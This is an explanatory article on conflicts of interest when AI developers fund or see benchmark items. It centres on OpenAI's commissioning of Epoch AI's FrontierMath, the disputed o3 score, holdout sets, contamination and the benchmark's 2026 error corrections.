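# When AI developers pay for the benchmarks that score them, or see the test items first

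## What a benchmark is and how funding or early sight of it creates a conflict of interest

An AI benchmark is a set of test questions and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers put the same questions to different AI models and compare the results. Developers, the companies that build the models, quote the scores when they release a new one. Some developers also pay for benchmarks that score their own models, or have access to the questions and answers when their rivals do not. This gives a company with a stake in the result some influence over the test. It also gives the evaluator, the organisation that builds the benchmark or runs models on it, a reason to keep that company happy. People disagree about whether this makes the scores unreliable, and about which part of the arrangement causes the problem.

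Much of the argument concerns FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that the research nonprofit Epoch AI built on commission from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns the 300 core problems and has access to all of them and to all but 50 of their solutions.

### Items and scores

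*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) uses a common definition of a benchmark as one or more datasets combined with a metric, which together represent some task or ability. The datasets hold the questions and their accepted answers. The metric is the formula that turns a model's responses into a number.

A single question in a benchmark is called an item. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI evaluators, distinguishes an item from a trial, which is one attempt at the item. Each item has a statement, which the model has to answer, and a reference solution, which is the accepted answer with its working.

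FrontierMath is one example. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a test in which a typical problem would take a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest would take days. The model reasons in text, can run Python code, and then submits a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing answer earns zero.

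A model's score is usually the share of items it gets right. If an evaluator writes a test of 100 mathematics items and a model answers 60 correctly, the model scores 60%.

Hardly anyone cares about those 100 questions for their own sake. NIST's *New Report*, an announcement from the US standards agency in February 2026, separates two quantities that a single percentage can combine. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the items in the test, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions. The two can differ by luck alone. If the model's true success rate on such questions is 60%, the standard error on 100 items is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, so scores of 56 or 64 would not be unusual. They can also differ because somebody fitted the model to the test. In either case, inflation is the part of a score that would disappear on fresh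 items of the same kind. Most of the worry about developers and benchmarks is about inflation that outsiders cannot see.

### Why developers care

A high benchmark score helps a developer sell its model. Branford and Kraft call benchmarks a lever for marketing, and describe how the top-ranked developer gains downloads, citations and public trust, while journalists repeat the numbers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* names business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the readers of evaluation reports. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* adds that good results help attract investment. The prestige presumably also helps with hiring, since researchers like to work for developers that set records.

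Governments also use benchmark scores. The European Union's AI Act, as Branford and Kraft point out, makes benchmarking for accuracy and robustness a condition of selling high-risk systems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, recommends that policymakers decide in advance what signs would make them revise their plans, and lists performance on privately held benchmarks among the indicators to watch. An inflated score could therefore mislead governments as well as customers. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues also observe that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models all score near the top and the test no longer separates them. Developing harder replacements requires continued funding.

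### Conflict of interest and cheating

Doctors and medical researchers have debated industry money for much longer than AI researchers have, and their terms are useful here too. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written for that field in the United States, defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. An evaluator's primary interest is accurate measurement. Its secondary interest might be its current contract, the hope of another, or the goodwill of a company whose models it needs to test.

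Under this definition, a conflict of interest exists whether or not anyone acts on it. Saying that an evaluator has one describes its situation and doesn't settle whether it is honest. The National Academies give practical reasons for defining a conflict this way. Outsiders can rarely establish motives, and seriously trying to would be intrusive and slow. People may also be influenced without noticing, so a sincere denial is weak evidence that they weren't.

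Who paid for a benchmark matters because many people who depend on its results cannot check them, especially when the test items are secret. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) finds that private tests reduce leaks but shift authority to the curator, who alone controls access, updates and scoring. Those tasks require judgement, even when a computer does the marking. When Epoch AI revised FrontierMath in June 2026, it reported errors in 42% of the problems, and someone had to decide which answers were wrong.

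Cheating, or misconduct, is an act, such as a developer training a model on test answers after promising not to, or an evaluator altering an answer key to please a sponsor. Either party can cheat without the other knowing, and a conflict of interest can exist for years without anyone cheating.

*IBIB* (2026) is a fair example of a disclosed conflict of interest. Its authors all work for Iterate.ai, a company that sells AI systems to businesses, and their benchmark ranks eleven systems from other suppliers, some of them competitors. They disclose this, state that they tested no Iterate product, and add that none of the suppliers could reply before publication. This gives readers reason to be cautious but not to accuse them of misconduct. Misconduct can also occur when a developer neither owns nor funds the test. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who said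 that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

Risks of this sort matter mainly because they can show up in averages even when no single case looks improper. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials and reports that results favoured the sponsor's treatment in 92% of those funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. The gap could have an innocent explanation, since companies may put their own money behind the treatments they expect to work. But a Cochrane Collaboration review, summarised in *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*, compared industry-sponsored studies with independent ones and found the sponsored studies more likely to report benefits and less likely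 to find harms. How far this transfers to AI is uncertain. Marking an integer right or wrong leaves less room for judgement than interpreting a drug trial, although choosing the test items still leaves plenty.

Conflicts of interest also reduce trust, even in honest evaluators. Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, showed people hypothetical research teams that combined a company, a university, a government agency and a campaign group in different ways. Including the company made people see the research as less fair, and therefore as a less legitimate source of knowledge.

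### Six ties between a developer and a benchmark

"OpenAI was involved in the benchmark" could mean several things, and each would give a developer something different. There are six ties worth keeping apart:

- Paying for the benchmark lets a developer influence what the test covers and how hard it is, and gives the evaluator a reason to want the next contract.
- Owning the items lets it decide who else may see them, and so refuse a rival.
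- Holding the statements lets it study what kinds of question come up and prepare similar material for training.
- Holding the solutions lets it mark its own attempts, and makes it possible to train a model on the answers.
- Running the test at will lets it score each unfinished version of a model and keep whatever raised the number.
- Controlling what the evaluator may publish lets it delay or bury a poor result, or keep its own role out of sight.

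These ties often come together in one contract, but a developer can also pay without seeing any questions. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists engagements with Google DeepMind and xAI for evaluations of models, including a 2026 evaluation of a Google DeepMind system on FrontierMath. OpenAI has exclusive access to part of that benchmark. Paying for an evaluation on a benchmark is a much weaker tie than owning its questions.

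A developer can also benefit greatly without funding or owning any part of a benchmark. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors write their own questions, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It has no fixed list of test items for a developer to buy. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that an undisclosed policy let a few preferred developers, chiefly Meta, Google and Amazon, test many versions of a model in private and publish only the score of the version they liked best.

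A funder can control whether its role in a benchmark is disclosed without controlling which results are published. Under the FrontierMath agreement, Epoch AI could publish any model's results but needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement.

A developer has privileged access to a benchmark when it can see the items, or run the test at will, and its rivals cannot. If an evaluator puts the whole benchmark online, every developer has the problem statements and solutions, so none gains an advantage over the others from having them.

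### Contamination, score-guided development and holdout sets

Putting everything online also risks contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. This can happen by accident, because developers train models on vast amounts of text from the web, where the test questions are published. *Benchmarking is Broken* cites audits that found over 45% overlap on question-answering benchmarks. In another check, OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly filled in masked answers from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, in 57% of cases, well above chance.

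The model in the earlier invented example can solve 60% of the questions on a 100-item test. If 15 of the items and their answers get into its training data and it memorises them all, it will answer all 15 correctly instead of the 9 it would have solved anyway. It will also solve 60% of the other 85, which is 51, so its score will rise from 60 to 66. The extra 6 points are inflation, and the model would not get them on a fresh set of questions.

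Inflation can also arise when no test item is in the training data. One cause is score-guided development, which means choosing between model versions, data or methods by their benchmark scores. Say the developer builds ten versions of its model, each with a true success rate of 60%, and runs all ten on the 100 items. Luck will give the scores a standard deviation of about 5 points. If the versions succeed and fail independently, the best of the ten will score around 67 on average, and the developer will announce that version even though it is no better than the other nine. Real versions of one model tend to miss the same questions, which shrinks the effect. They also differ in quality, so the top scorer may be a better model as well, but some of the gain is usually luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulated the same kind of selection on Chatbot Arena and found that testing ten variants raised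 the best score by roughly 100 points on the site's rating scale.

The standard statistical precaution against this is to tune on one set of questions and report results on another. NAAIMES lists failing to do so among "the most common and consequential mistakes" in eliciting a model's abilities. Its advice is for evaluators who adjust prompts and settings, but the same statistical reasoning applies to a developer that adjusts the model.

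A no-training agreement is a developer's promise, spoken or written, not to train models on the benchmark items it holds. According to Branford and Kraft, OpenAI's agreement with Epoch AI was verbal. A developer could keep such a promise and still announce whichever of its ten versions scored highest by luck.

The evaluator's main defence is a holdout set, which consists of items, or only their solutions, that the evaluator withholds from a developer that has the rest. In the invented test, the evaluator might hand over 80 items and withhold 20. If the developer's model then solves 72 of the 80 (90%) but only 12 of the 20 (60%), and the two groups are equally hard, the higher score is probably due in good part to the developer having seen the questions. The evaluator could instead hand over all 100 problem statements and withhold 20 of the solutions. Epoch AI chose this form, called a solution-only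 holdout, for its set of 50 FrontierMath problems. The developer cannot copy the withheld answers from the evaluator's files, but it can read the questions and try to work out the answers itself.

An evaluator can go further and share no test data with any developer. In NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, developers volunteer their models for testing on blind data in the agency's closed environment.

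## What happened with FrontierMath from 2024 to 2026

### From the pilot to the launch

Nat Friedman, a technology investor and former chief executive of the software company GitHub, paid for a pilot of FrontierMath. Epoch AI then needed more money to build the full benchmark and approached several possible funders before it reached an agreement with OpenAI, which contributed technical expertise as well as funding. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems.

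More than 60 mathematicians wrote problems for the benchmark. They signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch AI told them not to email the problems or work on them in shared online editors, in case the text leaked. According to The Decoder, the agreements covered only the confidentiality of the problems, and most of the mathematicians reportedly believed that only Epoch AI would use their work. Given these precautions, they had little reason to suspect that an AI company would receive the problems and their solutions.

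Epoch AI launched FrontierMath on 7 November 2024 with a paper that did not mention OpenAI. Much of the benchmark's appeal was that its problems were new and unpublished. Meyer (2025) explains in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*, a Fortune magazine report, that this was supposed to rule out contamination. Leading models of the time solved fewer than 2% of the problems.

Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's role. It asked before the launch, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before announcing its own score, about six weeks after the launch.

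### The day of the record score

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The company reported a score of 25.2% on FrontierMath, against a previous best of 2.0%. OpenAI, which had paid for the benchmark and held the answers, ran and scored this test itself. Epoch AI had no part in it, as the notes in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* confirm.

On the same day, Epoch AI posted the fifth version of its paper, with a new footnote: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." According to the timestamps, this version went online about seven hours before OpenAI's livestream. The footnote did not mention money, or that OpenAI owned the problems and had answers to them. Epoch AI also announced the partnership publicly, but later acknowledged that it had not explained the ownership and access terms at the time.

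### A contractor's complaint

In January 2025 an Epoch AI contractor, posting as "meemi", published a complaint on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with people who work on AI safety. The contractor's main charge was that Epoch AI had not told the mathematicians about OpenAI's involvement, even after the o3 announcement. The contractor also passed on a rumour that OpenAI had the problems and answers and used them for validation, which could mean that OpenAI used the scores to guide development. The contractor knew of no agreement that would stop OpenAI from training on the material.

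Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, replied on the forum with an apology and confirmed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions. Besiroglu said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from revealing the partnership until around the time of the o3 launch, and that Epoch AI should have pushed harder for the right to be open, particularly with the people writing the problems. Besiroglu added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, and that there was a holdout set OpenAI had not seen.

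OpenAI said little. On 21 January Meyer reported that the company had not yet answered a question about whether it used its access when training o3. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the company, was meanwhile calling its presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful". Nat McAleese of OpenAI denied on Twitter that the company had used FrontierMath data at all to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor o1. Taken at face value, his denial rules out using FrontierMath scores to guide development as well as training on the data, so it goes further than the no-training agreement. The contractor conceded that, if McAleese was right, the rumour about validation had been wrong and misleading.

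### The terms of the agreement

Epoch AI then published a statement of the terms. It explained that OpenAI owns the 300 problems, and that Epoch AI withholds only the solutions to the 50 holdout problems, which OpenAI also owns. Epoch AI may test any company's models and publish the results, but it may not share the questions and answers with anyone else unless OpenAI agrees in writing.

The restriction on sharing makes OpenAI's access exclusive. Epoch AI could not send the same files to Google or Anthropic, because OpenAI owned them. But Epoch AI was free to publish, so OpenAI could not suppress an unwelcome result, and one arrived within a few months.

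The statement does not mention training, so Besiroglu's description of a verbal agreement remained the main public evidence that OpenAI had promised anything about it. The statement also revealed that OpenAI had commissioned another set of even harder problems.

### Where the accounts conflict

Epoch AI's staff had by now described the arrangement several times, and the descriptions did not all agree.

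| Subject | One statement | Another statement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the holdout set existed | Besiroglu, quoted by Meyer, described a set that "enables us to independently verify model capabilities" | Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, quoted by The Decoder, called it a set "we are developing"; Epoch AI was still "finalizing" it when it published the terms |
| What OpenAI would see of it | Besiroglu called the set "unseen-by-OpenAI" | Epoch AI wrote that OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions |
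| Who paid for it | Besiroglu wrote on Twitter on 20 December 2024 that the set had independent funding | Epoch AI wrote that OpenAI had commissioned these problems too, and would own them |
| What the contract forbade | Besiroglu said that it prevented Epoch AI from disclosing who the funder was | Epoch AI wrote that it could have told contributors that an AI company was the sponsor |

The statements about the contract are compatible. Besiroglu was talking about naming OpenAI, while the later statement was about telling contributors that an AI company was paying, without saying which one. Epoch AI had told a few of the mathematicians that much. The contract therefore explains why the mathematicians did not hear OpenAI's name, but not why many of them heard nothing about industry money. Epoch AI accepts that it should have communicated with them more systematically.

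The statements about the holdout set are harder to reconcile, and they matter more for the o3 score. Besiroglu's wording suggested that Epoch AI could already check OpenAI's results on problems the company had never seen, which it could not yet do. Glazer believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it before testing the model on the holdout set, which was still in preparation. The safeguard was therefore unfinished when OpenAI announced 25.2%. The planned set was also weaker than "unseen" implies, because it held back only the solutions.

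In its statement of terms, Epoch AI did not explain the change regarding who paid for the holdout set. Its plans may have changed between December and January. Independent funding would have counted in the set's favour, but Epoch AI no longer claimed it when it set out the terms.

Accounts also differ on how the secrecy ended. The Decoder describes an agreement that kept OpenAI's support confidential until the o3 announcement, which suggests the contract set the timing. Epoch AI describes a requirement to get permission, with no date attached. If Epoch AI is right, OpenAI could have allowed disclosure at the November launch but chose not to, for reasons the public record does not show.

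### Epoch AI's own test of o3

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and Epoch AI published its own results on 18 April, in which the released model scored about 10%. Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s o3* that two smaller OpenAI models did better, with o4-mini scoring highest at 15% to 19%.

A post dated 12 March 2025, apparently by Epoch AI and preserved on the site Lightnews, says that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and that the UK government's AI Security Institute separately funded Epoch AI's evaluations of models.

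Epoch AI offered three possible reasons for the gap between 25% and 10%:

- OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and lets it run code, keep notes and try again.
- OpenAI may have allowed more test-time computing, which means letting the model reason for longer or make more attempts before it commits to an answer.
- The problem sets were different. OpenAI used 180 problems from a version of November 2024, and Epoch AI used 290 from a version of February 2025.

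The model had also changed. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had made the released o3 cheaper to run and more useful in general, according to Candid.Technology. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version on its own reasoning puzzles, said every version of o3 on sale was smaller than the one it had tested.

The change of problem set is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 solved. If all 180 stayed in the benchmark and the December model failed every problem added since, it would still have solved 45 of 290, or about 16%. The rest of the difference must come from the model, the scaffold, the amount of compute or random variation between runs.

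Differences in computing probably explain much of the gap between OpenAI's score and Epoch AI's. BusinessGhana points out that OpenAI's December results included a lower-bound score alongside the headline one, and that the lower score matched Epoch AI's result. A similar gap had appeared with o3-mini earlier in 2025, when OpenAI reported 32% with a Python tool and Epoch AI got 11%. Glazer, who had o3-mini's written reasoning from OpenAI's high-scoring run, described it as extremely long and said the model used the extra length to catch its own mistakes and back out of dead ends. That is consistent with real problem-solving on a large computing budget and is some evidence against the idea that the model was reciting answers, though it concerns o3-mini and not the model that scored 25.2%.

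So the April result shows that the December headline reported a level of performance that customers could not buy, but not that OpenAI misreported anything. It also was not the check that Glazer had promised in January. The April figure covers all 290 private problems, which are private only in the sense that Epoch AI has not published them. OpenAI had all the problem statements and most of the solutions.

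### Tier 4 and the access figures for 2026

The harder problems that OpenAI had commissioned became Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, and the original 300 became Tiers 1–3. To finish Tier 4, Epoch AI invited several dozen mathematicians to a two-day symposium in 2025. Each participant brought a problem based on a technique from their own research, then worked with colleagues in nearby fields to make it harder to solve with the methods AI models were using. This time, Epoch AI stated on the invitation page that OpenAI was paying and had access to the FrontierMath datasets "for evaluations", apart from a held-out portion.

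Epoch AI holds back whole problems in Tier 4, a stricter arrangement than in Tiers 1–3, where it holds back only solutions. The figures below come from Epoch AI's 2026 post *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and describe the benchmark before its June 2026 revision. They exclude the twelve problems that Epoch AI has published as samples.

| | Private problems | Statements OpenAI has | Solutions OpenAI has | What Epoch AI withholds |
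|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 | 53 solutions |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 | 20 problems with their solutions |

The holdout set for Tiers 1–3 had grown slightly, from the planned 50 to 53, by the time of the March 2025 post. Across both sets, OpenAI had about 94% of the private statements and 78% of the private solutions. Epoch AI has also scored some OpenAI models separately on the problems it withholds.

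Scores on Tier 4 climbed quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13% in 2025, solving six of 48 problems, one more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31%, or 15 problems. GPT-5.4 Pro then reached 38% on Tier 4 and 50% on Tiers 1–3.

GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that no earlier model had solved. Epoch AI found in a preliminary analysis that the model had apparently come across a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint. This was legitimate, because the rules allow models to look up mathematical papers. Still, even when a problem is kept secret, the ideas needed to solve it may already be in the literature.

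### Errors in 42% of the problems

In 2026, a large part of the benchmark turned out to be faulty. In January, Epoch AI corrected two Tier 4 problems. One had a faulty grading program, and fixing it gave five versions of OpenAI's models a point they had already earned. The other had an error in the problem statement. Epoch AI also found a mistake in one of its public sample problems, which several models had been answering correctly as printed.

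On 11 May, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a broader, AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI said it believed most of the flags were valid. Human reviewers then went through the set, and on 12 June Epoch AI released version 2, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the numbers behind that percentage. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4. It removed another 5 from Tiers 1–3 and 7 from Tier 4. In total, it corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems. Tier 4, the hardest set, lost the most because 7 of its 50 problems could not be fixed or were not worth fixing. Version 2 has 338 problems, with 295 in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4. Twelve of the 338 are public.

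Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". All the models scored higher on the corrected version, and their ranking stayed similar. When the reference solution is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly loses the point, unless it has learned the faulty answer. The errors probably lowered most scores, including o3's, so it is unwise to compare a score from 2024 with one from late 2026.

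Part of what looked like the limit of the models in 2025 was presumably a fault in the test. By October 2025, models had between them solved 57% of FrontierMath at least once, and the researcher Greg Burnham argued in a newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math* that less than 70% of the benchmark was within reach of the models of the day. Version 2 left 58% of the original problems unchanged. The 57% and 58% figures may be close by coincidence, because a model can sometimes reach the official answer to a flawed problem.

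These faults have no obvious connection to OpenAI's funding. Similar faults can occur in any set of problems so hard that few people can check them. Secrecy may have delayed their discovery, since outside mathematicians could examine only the few published samples.

The revision also made the access figures out of date. Epoch AI removed twelve problems, so the counts of 290, 237 and 28 cannot all still be correct. On its pages for version 2, Epoch AI repeats that OpenAI funded the benchmark and "has exclusive access to a subset", and refers readers to a conflict-of-interest statement for details. Its Tier 4 page still carried that notice on 17 November 2026, and the page's change log had no entry later than June.

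### A benchmark close to its ceiling

FrontierMath is now nearly saturated. When version 2 came out in June 2026, Claude Fable 5, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI. Tier 4 is meant to be much harder, so the near-identical scores suggest that the difficulty tiers no longer mean much for the best models. Tier 4 has only 41 private problems, so a score of 88% leaves about five unsolved, and each problem changes the score by more than two percentage points.

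In September the gap closed almost completely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the company's new model had scored 98% on Tier 4, which would mean it missed one of 41 problems.

OpenAI had exclusive access to the problems, but Anthropic led in June without it, so by 2026 a developer did not need access to do very well on them. This does not establish how much the access helped OpenAI in December 2024, when the best score by any other model was 2% and solving a few extra problems would have made a visible difference.

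Epoch AI has since moved on to questions that nobody had solved when it chose them, so there is no answer key for a sponsor to hold. For one such collection, Open Problems, it sells access to the programs that check proposed solutions. On its *FrontierMath* page, Epoch AI commits to offering that access uniformly and giving no one exclusive rights.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced another collection, public from the start, of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open as of August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a catalogue of Erdős's problems, picked them for their significance and difficulty. A model has a budget of $300 per problem to prove or disprove it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In the first official run, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and the other four models solved none.

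## The view that developer funding and access are acceptable if the items are not trained on

Besiroglu, Glazer and McAleese defended OpenAI's conduct or its o3 score during the dispute of January 2025, and some months later Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, defended the decision to build the benchmark. Several commenters on LessWrong took their side. Nobody wrote out the whole case in one place, but they made several independent arguments, in which they assumed that OpenAI did not train on the items. One commenter saw nothing wrong with an organisation concerned with AI safety taking a developer's money, as long as it didn't deny doing so.

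### A client normally owns what it commissions

Epoch AI makes this argument when it says that OpenAI owns the questions and has access to the solutions "as is typical of commissioned work". The implied reasoning is that a client normally owns the work it pays for and receives a copy, and OpenAI paid for the 300 problems, so its ownership and access are ordinary. Epoch AI also kept the freedom an evaluator most needs, which is the right to test any company's models and publish the results.

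This seems right as a description of how contracts work. But FrontierMath is an unusual commission, because its purpose is to grade the client in public. Ownership settles who may use the problems, but not how far others should believe the owner's score on them. Similarly, a car maker that commissions a safety test may well own it, but buyers may still doubt the rating its own cars receive.

The argument would be stronger if developers refused to pay on any other terms, but OpenAI was apparently willing to do business without exclusive rights. Epoch AI lists a 2026 engagement with OpenAI for the Open Problems verifier, which Epoch AI offers to everyone on the same terms. The two cases are not quite alike, since a program that checks solutions reveals less than a file of answers. Epoch AI has also stopped relying on the custom. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla committed the organisation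 to keeping ownership of its future benchmarks and giving AI companies equitable access, either by publishing the benchmarks or by charging any company a fee.

### A developer needs a clean test more than anyone

Besiroglu wrote that developers "benefit greatly from having truly uncontaminated test sets", and McAleese called hard, uncontaminated benchmarks "incredibly valuable". The argument runs as follows:

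1. A developer needs to know how good its models really are.
2. Training on a test's items destroys the developer's ability to learn this from the test.
3. Very hard tests are scarce and expensive to replace.
4. So a developer that has paid for one has a strong reason not to train on it.

Training on test answers can mislead the developer itself. Suppose a developer compares two training methods using a test of 100 items that neither model was trained on. One model scores 60 and the other 75, so the developer picks the second method. If it had trained both models on the answers, both might have scored close to 100, and it could have spent heavily on the worse method without knowing. Even a critic who worried about other uses of the data thought FrontierMath was too valuable for OpenAI to waste by having a model memorise it.

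This is a good reason to doubt that OpenAI deliberately trained on the problems. But it depends on the company valuing accurate measurement more than the publicity from one record score, and people within a large company may disagree about that. It also offers little protection against accidental training. A mathematician who wrote problems for FrontierMath remarked that people often fail to notice they are training on test data.

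The contractor who made the original complaint raised a further difficulty. A developer that values a clean test would most obviously use it to decide which models and methods to keep, as in the example above, and that is score-guided development. So the stronger the argument that OpenAI would avoid training on the items, the more reason there is to expect it to use the scores this way. A defender could reply that an honest test mostly guides a developer towards real improvements. One commenter doubted that FrontierMath gave OpenAI much extra help, since the company could set aside some of its own training problems as a test, or take a little longer and hire mathematicians itself.

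### McAleese's denial and the short time available

McAleese said that FrontierMath data did not guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". He said OpenAI had not trained on anything derived from FrontierMath, inspired by it or aimed at it. He also said the company had downloaded the problems for its evaluations long after it froze the training data, and had looked at o3's results only after picking the version of the model it would announce.

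The order of events matters most, because a developer can't use a FrontierMath score to choose a model version if it first sees the score after choosing.

The timing gives him some support, as even meemi, the contractor who made the original complaint, pointed out in *All of meemi's Comments + Replies*. Work on the problems began in about September 2024, and OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December, so OpenAI had any of the material for at most three or four months, and perhaps much less. meemi thought it made sense that this version of o3 "wasn't guided at all by FrontierMath".

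A short period makes heavy use of the data less likely, but a developer can quickly score several nearly finished models and keep the best. So the dates alone can't confirm McAleese's account of the order of events. Download records and dated evaluation logs could confirm or refute it, but OpenAI holds them.

The point about timing also applies only to the first models. McAleese's denial covered o1 and o3. By the time GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro set their records, OpenAI had been able to consult most of the original problems for many months, so defending those scores would require a new statement about how the company had used the problems.

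### A faked score would come out when the model went on sale

Glazer gave his personal opinion on Reddit that OpenAI's 25% score was "legit", meaning that OpenAI had not trained on the dataset, and said the company had "no incentive to lie about internal benchmarking performances". The economist Paul Romer quotes and disputes this statement in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. A LessWrong commenter made a point similar to Glazer's, that faking progress would be a very bad move for a company able to make real progress.

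Behind this is an argument about getting caught:

1. OpenAI would soon sell o3, and outsiders, including Epoch AI, could then test it and publish what they found.
2. If OpenAI had faked the score, the outsiders would get a much lower one.
3. The embarrassment would cost OpenAI more than the headline had earned.
4. So OpenAI had no good reason to fake it.

The argument works for only one of the two ways OpenAI could have faked the score. A retest might well have exposed a made-up number. But if OpenAI had trained o3 on the answers, a retest on the same problems would have produced the same inflated score, because the model would have memorized them. Only withheld or newly written problems could have exposed that. Glazer evidently understood this, since he wanted o3 tested on unseen problems before Epoch AI vouched for the score.

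To expose even an invented score, a retest has to use something close to the original model and settings. When Epoch AI reported a much lower score in April 2025, the model, the problem set and perhaps the computing budget were all different. These differences offered so many innocent explanations for the gap that it was hard to tell whether the company had lied. A reader replying to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post about the similar gap for o3-mini, complained that it was hard to get an answer to the literal question of how well a model does on FrontierMath.

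Results from OpenAI's later models offer some indirect support for Glazer. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3, so a score of 25% from a costly OpenAI system about fifteen months earlier was not absurd. This makes the December score more believable but does not confirm it. A proper check would have tested the December model, with its original scaffold and computing budget, on problems whose statements and solutions OpenAI had never held.

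### A developer can get more out of its own model

A model's score on a hard test depends on how much effort the tester puts into drawing out its best performance, which researchers call elicitation. A developer knows its model's quirks, has its own scaffolds and owns or rents enormous amounts of computing power, while a nonprofit has to economise. Supporters of this view argue that if the aim is to find out what a model can do at its best, it makes sense to let the developer run the test.

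One commenter estimated that OpenAI's attempt at the ARC Prize Foundation's puzzles had cost about $400,000, which was trivial for OpenAI but equal to two or three researchers' salaries at Epoch AI.

Glazer's account of the scores supports the claim that the developer can get more out of its model than outsiders can. Glazer explains in *All of Elliot Glazer's Comments + Replies* that OpenAI's announcements for o3 and o3-mini each included one result of 10% or less and another of 25% or more. Epoch AI's own result for o3-mini was 11%, close to the lower figure. He was fairly sure that no member of the public could get the higher performance out of the model. An outside test on ordinary settings would therefore have missed a capability OpenAI already had, which anyone forecasting next year's AI would want to know about.

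But Glazer also said that Epoch AI didn't know what the higher scores meant. They might reflect extreme amounts of computing, extra tools, a better scaffold or majority voting, in which the model attempts a problem many times and submits its most common answer. A best-effort score is hard to interpret when nobody outside the company knows how it was produced.

The argument shows that the developer's software and money are useful, but that alone doesn't justify access, because OpenAI could have supplied both to Epoch AI without receiving the problems. The argument works only if that was impractical, perhaps because the scaffold was secret or too awkward to move. The sources for this side of the dispute don't show that it was.

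Evaluators also have more money than they did. Epoch AI lists a July 2026 grant of $600,000 for computing from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. The Erdős collection has a budget of $300 per problem for each model, or up to $20,400 across 68 problems. This is still well below the commenter's figure for OpenAI's ARC attempt, but it is fixed and published, so readers know what the score cost.

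### Better public knowledge outweighs the help to one company

Sevilla defends the arrangement by pointing to what the public gains. He writes in Epoch AI's account of its mission that, by default, a few people working closely on AI hold most of the information about it, while policymakers, journalists and other industries get a limited and delayed view. He argues that society will make better decisions on average if more people know more about AI. Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, to show how far AI could solve new and difficult problems, and took money from a company willing to fund it. Sevilla thinks the risk was worth taking because FrontierMath became a popular measure of what AI can do.

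FrontierMath did become popular. Our World in Data, a website that charts long-term global trends, publishes the benchmark's scores with a note that OpenAI funded it and that OpenAI's models are among those tested.

A benchmark can also give the public information that a developer's announcements leave out, as Adamczewski and Bloom argue in *FrontierMath Erdős*, building on a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao. When a company announces that its AI has solved an open problem, outsiders don't know how many other problems it tried, what the attempts cost or how much human experts helped. The announced successes are "a numerator without a denominator". A benchmark with a fixed list of problems, a fixed budget and no human help supplies this information and lets people compare different companies' models, though it can't by itself rule out contamination. However, this argument is about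 tests run under controlled conditions, and outsiders did not have that kind of control over OpenAI's own run of o3 in December 2024.

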